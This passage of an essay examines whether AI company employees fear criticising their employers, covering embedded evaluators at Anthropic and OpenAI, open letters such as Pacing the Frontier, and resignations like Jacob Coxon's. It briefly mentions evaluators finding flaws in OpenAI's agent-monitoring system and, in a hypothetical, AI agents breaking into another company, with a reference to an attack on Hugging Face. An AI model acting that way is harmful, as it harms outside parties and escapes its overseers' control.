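That figure is weak evidence that reporting internally is riskier, because most whistleblowers start inside the company anyway. If 95% of all whistleblowers did so, reporting internally would carry no extra risk. If only 75% did, as among people who won SEC awards, internal reporters would suffer retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. The award winners may not be typical, so the true ratio is unknown. Reporting internally probably does add some risk, if only because an employer can't punish a report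 it doesn't know about.

AIWI itself gives less drastic advice. It recommends that employees see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, which seems right for anyone with a lot of equity at stake. It also runs a service that lets insiders ask independent experts a question anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This could help a researcher who isn't sure whether what she has seen is dangerous.

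### Telling an evaluator

An outside evaluator working inside a company could serve as the independent organisation called for in *A Right to Warn*. Until recently, evaluators had too little access for this role. For example, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it removed nothing.

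On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk.

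OpenAI has tried two versions with tighter limits. In the first, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of that pilot. For the second, OpenAI signed longer agreements with four organisations in November. One was Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project.

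| | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Two | Six |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; others only once OpenAI knows |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact; OpenAI got the full 61 pages | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |

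If Halden had Anthropic's terms, Ines could describe the failed test to the METR staff in her office, and nobody could fairly call it a leak. SB 53 still wouldn't protect the conversation, but Halden would encourage it, and METR could publish a finding without the company's approval.

She might still want to know whether METR would keep her name from Halden. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. It isn't clear whether Anthropic has agreed. Private interviews would matter most to employees who want to criticise a leader, because they would least want to be overheard.

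METR also can't see customer data, details of model architecture or legally privileged material. If Halden's lawyers investigate a complaint from Ines, their notes may be privileged, and METR might then be unable to check how Halden treated her. AIWI raised a similar worry about OpenAI's hotline, because the policy doesn't stop the company from claiming privilege over its discussions of a report.

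METR's independence is also disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, partly because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The new terms, which came out a month after his article, don't remove either problem. A worried employee may find it easier to confide in someone she knows, but she may also wonder who else that person is friends with.

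OpenAI's rules make a confidential approach much harder. In the summer pilot, the two researchers had an escort whenever they were on site. In November, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee without advance approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. The company would therefore have to know before an evaluator could help an employee who had come to it because she was afraid of her managers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

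OpenAI responded that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. The company has good reason to want some control. The Straits Times reported that AI companies worry evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and an evaluator who can discuss anything with any employee will learn many. But OpenAI could protect its secrets by restricting topics, as Anthropic does with model architecture, without requiring notice of each conversation.

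The evaluators' assignments also limit which complaints they can use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that embedded evaluators should check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four November projects does this. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo that they believed the company had skipped a promised test, the complaint would fall outside Apollo's assignment, even if OpenAI had approved the conversation.

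## If staff are afraid, why do so many criticise their companies in public?

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a public warning that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it. Others have criticised their employers under their own names, or resigned with statements that millions of people read. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear keeps AI staff quiet, unless one considers whom they criticised.

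### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement published on 28 July, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns of a real risk that AI would then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and says competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and political means of controlling the speed of this research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

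There were 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that October, later put the total at 1,386 in a post quoted by thezvi. She guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signers who worked at OpenAI.

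The website lists signers by name, usually with their job titles, though it is unclear whether every signer's name was public. The names at the top include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; and Meta AI's chief scientist. By the day after the launch, 76 signers had added personal comments.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Sam Altman said in a podcast interview the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". So an OpenAI engineer who signed was asking the government to prepare for something her own chief executive thought might be necessary.

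The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could support it even if they thought it was too early to slow down, and without endorsing any particular view of the danger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found signers with serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

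Nobody seems to have felt much pressure to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, either. If Wang's guess is right, more than 12,000 people at frontier developers didn't sign it, although some of their most senior colleagues had. By contrast, about 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

The letter is therefore a poor test of whether staff dare to disagree with their leaders, but it does show that hundreds of them could openly call their companies' main project dangerous. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in his comment on the website, called the situation a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and in most industries an employee who described the product that way would expect to lose his job soon.

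### Letters to their own bosses

Staff have been more careful when asking something of their own company. In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for the same uses. Employees of both companies signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that asked their leaders to refuse too.

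The organisers checked that signers worked at the two companies but let them sign anonymously. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. Roughly half of all the signatures at that point were anonymous. The letter eventually gathered nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

This is probably the best public measure of caution among current AI staff, because each signer could freely choose whether to give their name. But it doesn't show whom the anonymous half feared. The signers were opposing the US government as well as lobbying their employers, and an engineer on a work visa might worry more about the government. Some may just have wanted to avoid online abuse from strangers. Since signers lost nothing by hiding their names, even slightly nervous people had reason to do it.

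More than 100 Google AI employees made a similar request in a letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. The Decoder reports that Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, so the employees were writing to a sympathetic executive.

Over 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, in November 2025, warning that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy", to jobs and to the planet. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes the signers as unnamed. Amazon's workforce differs greatly from a frontier developer's, and many of its staff would be easier to replace than an AI researcher.

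No company appears to have punished anyone for signing these letters. OpenAI dismissed Wang about two months after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, but the company said the dismissal had nothing to do with raising concerns. She disputes its account.

### Critics with a badge

In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised his employer alone and under his own name. OpenAI had used subpoenas to demand documents from Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had worked on California's SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI was using its legal fight with Elon Musk as an excuse to intimidate critics.

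OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had backed Musk in the case and that its funding raised legitimate questions. He also said subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit.

In his response, Achiam wrote that he was speaking at "possibly a risk to my whole career" and that "this doesn't seem great". He urged OpenAI not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

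A senior employee evidently thought that criticising how OpenAI treated its critics could end his career, and he did it anyway. Nine months later he was still a researcher there and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which Encode had helped organise. He may have overestimated the risk. But he had also publicly given people reason to suspect retaliation if OpenAI dismissed him, which must have made punishing him more awkward. A less prominent employee wouldn't have had that protection. Keeping his job also doesn't rule out a quieter penalty, such as a missed promotion.

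Current staff now commonly express alarm in public about AI itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that concern increases with seniority. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a co-ordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

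These are startling things to say about one's own work, but they are within the range of accepted opinion in the field. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). This is closer to criticism of his employer, but he softened it by saying he believed the company was trying its best.

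### Resigning in order to speak

Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's safety culture when he left in May 2024. This doesn't seem to have hurt his career, since he signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later as an Anthropic employee. But Leike had co-led a well-known research team, and Anthropic, which presents itself as more careful than its competitors, had good reason to hire him.

Jacob Coxon was much less prominent. He was a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. He gave up his unvested equity when he resigned on 8 September 2026. A former OpenAI colleague described him to the Wall Street Journal as a "normal researcher".

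Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon shared his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered a job in safety. The Free Press Journal reports that he had arranged the move a week before he quit. He said that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race". This suggests that he left out of conscience, and nothing he has said publicly suggests that he feared his managers.

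On X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff didn't grasp how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were locked in a race. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that it would.

He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press "to sound sensible" but express them privately (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). If so, some of the most powerful people in these companies also censor themselves. They can hardly be afraid of being fired by a manager, but they may fear looking foolish or upsetting investors.

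The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, though insiders had said much the same before. Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google announced their own departures that week. Engels told NBC News, "There are no adults in the room." Members of Congress from both parties called for action, and the New York City Council invited Coxon to testify.

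Anthropic's leaders didn't attack Coxon. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The hostility came from AI enthusiasts outside the company, who called his exit part of a plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Supporters and critics called him a whistleblower. He rejects the label because he wasn't revealing secrets, only saying in public what researchers say to one another.

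Resigning did not free him to say everything. In November he drew attention to a chart in Anthropic's investor presentation that showed training becoming more efficient at an accelerating rate but had no figures on its vertical axis. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reports that he wished he could discuss the absolute numbers but would not break his confidentiality agreement. Without those numbers, the public could not check his opinion of the chart.

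He also accused OpenAI of recklessness while he still owned shares that he needed its permission to sell. In November he called the shares "blood money", said he liked money and, after some ridicule, promised to donate their whole value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). OpenAI's power over his shares hadn't kept him quiet in September, before he made that promise. However, OpenAI was planning to list on the stock market in 2027, which would let him sell without its permission.

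Former OpenAI staff had already gone further by criticising a specific company decision. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a court brief in Musk's lawsuit. The same month, nine former employees signed a letter to California's attorney general opposing the plan to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). No current employee appears to have joined the brief or the letter.

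### Who criticises whom

Sorting the cases by target makes the pattern easier to see.

| Target | Current employees | People leaving or already gone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI race, or AI's dangers in general | *Pacing the Frontier*; Hubinger, Marks and Williams | Coxon, Benton, Engels |
| Their own company's conduct or plans | Achiam, by name; the Google and OpenAI letter, about half anonymous; the Amazon letter, unnamed | Leike; Coxon; the former OpenAI staff who opposed its restructuring |
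| A named leader | Senior OpenAI staff in 2023, privately to the board; SpaceX engineers in 2022, whom the company fired | Geoffrey Irving and Todor Markov, on Altman; Devin Kim, on Jimmy Ba |

Among current staff, criticism gets rarer or more anonymous the closer its target is to their own company's leaders. Hardly anyone still employed at a frontier developer has publicly attacked their own chief executive's character. Even Coxon, after leaving, told NBC that he thought the people running the companies were "completely genuine" about wanting to slow down.

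AI researchers may criticise their companies in public so often because they are hard to replace and can easily find other jobs. Leike went to a competitor, and Benton to METR. Having another job to go to reduces what a critic can lose, though it may not make up for unvested equity. But this can't explain why the same people speak freely about extinction and keep quiet about their bosses. Hubinger would be nearly as employable after criticising Amodei as he was after forecasting disaster, though chief executives who feared similar criticism might be less willing to hire him.

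Signing with many others offers some protection. Suppose Halden fires four signers of a letter at random. If 20 people have signed, each has a 20% chance of dismissal, so Ines, who has $2 million in unvested equity, faces an expected loss of $400,000. With 400 signers, the chance is 1% and her expected loss is $20,000. But companies don't choose at random. SpaceX targeted the people who had written and distributed its letter, and they would have been at just as much risk with 4,000 signatures. Amazon's signers withheld their names even though a thousand colleagues had signed with them.

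Some companies do seem to tolerate dissent. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that until OpenAI dismissed them, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". This is useful evidence in OpenAI's favour because they had a grievance against it, though praising the old culture also made the dismissals look like a sharper break. Achiam's survival at OpenAI is further evidence of tolerance. Hubinger's posts are weaker evidence about Anthropic, because its chief executive signed *Pacing the Frontier* and largely agreed with Coxon. Coxon insists that the warnings of danger are "not a marketing stunt", and he may well be right about the people making them, but even sincere warnings may help a company that wants regulation or wants its models to seem powerful.

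The pattern in the table is best explained by whom the criticism targets. A warning about the AI race spreads the blame across everyone involved, and an employee can make it while praising her own company as the most responsible competitor. An attack on the chief executive singles out one person, who may have power over the critic's job.

Fear of retaliation is probably part of the reason staff criticise their companies more than their leaders, but the public cases can't show how large a part. Most employees may like their chief executive or think public attacks on colleagues are unprofessional, and if so, few would make them even if it were safe. People who dislike a leader are also more likely to leave, so the table would show more criticism from former staff even if nobody had been afraid. And the only dismissals over an open attack on a leader were at SpaceX in 2022, four years before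 it became an AI company.

### The critics nobody hears

Over a thousand signatures don't show that AI staff are unafraid, because outsiders can count the people who spoke but not everyone who wanted to. Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each, and outsiders see 100 employees at each criticise the company in public. At the first, 125 employees have serious criticisms, so 25 keep quiet. At the second, 800 have serious criticisms, so 700 keep quiet.

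Public criticism can even increase while employees become more afraid to speak. If a tenth of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried and half of those say so, it has 50 public critics. Then its AI agents break into another company. This leaves 600 employees worried, but managers have become stricter and only a fifth of them speak. The company now has 120 public critics, although each worried employee is much less likely to speak. The attack on Hugging Face may have alarmed staff in the same way, so the wave of criticism in summer 2026 doesn't prove that speaking had become safer.

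Many of the people who didn't sign *Pacing the Frontier* must have disagreed with it, never seen it or been too busy to care, so an employee's silence doesn't necessarily mean they are afraid.

A survey could separate these groups by asking staff whether they had a serious criticism, whether they had voiced it and, if not, what had stopped them. It would have to ask separately about the industry, the company and the chief executive. Frightened people may not trust a promise of anonymity, but researchers can get around this with a *list experiment*. They give half the staff four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same four plus a fifth: "I have kept quiet about a criticism of the chief executive because I feared the consequences." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% of staff have kept quiet out of fear, though nobody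 has had to admit it. With 200 people in each half, the estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points, so researchers would probably have to combine several companies to get a large enough sample.

Vesting dates would make another good test. An engineer's opinions are much the same a week before and a week after her first shares vest, but afterwards she no longer stands to lose those shares if the company fires her. If public criticism jumps just after people pass such dates, fear of losing the shares was holding them back. If it doesn't, that fear probably matters less than you would expect from the sums. Outsiders can already collect the public posts, but they would need the companies or the employees to supply the dates.
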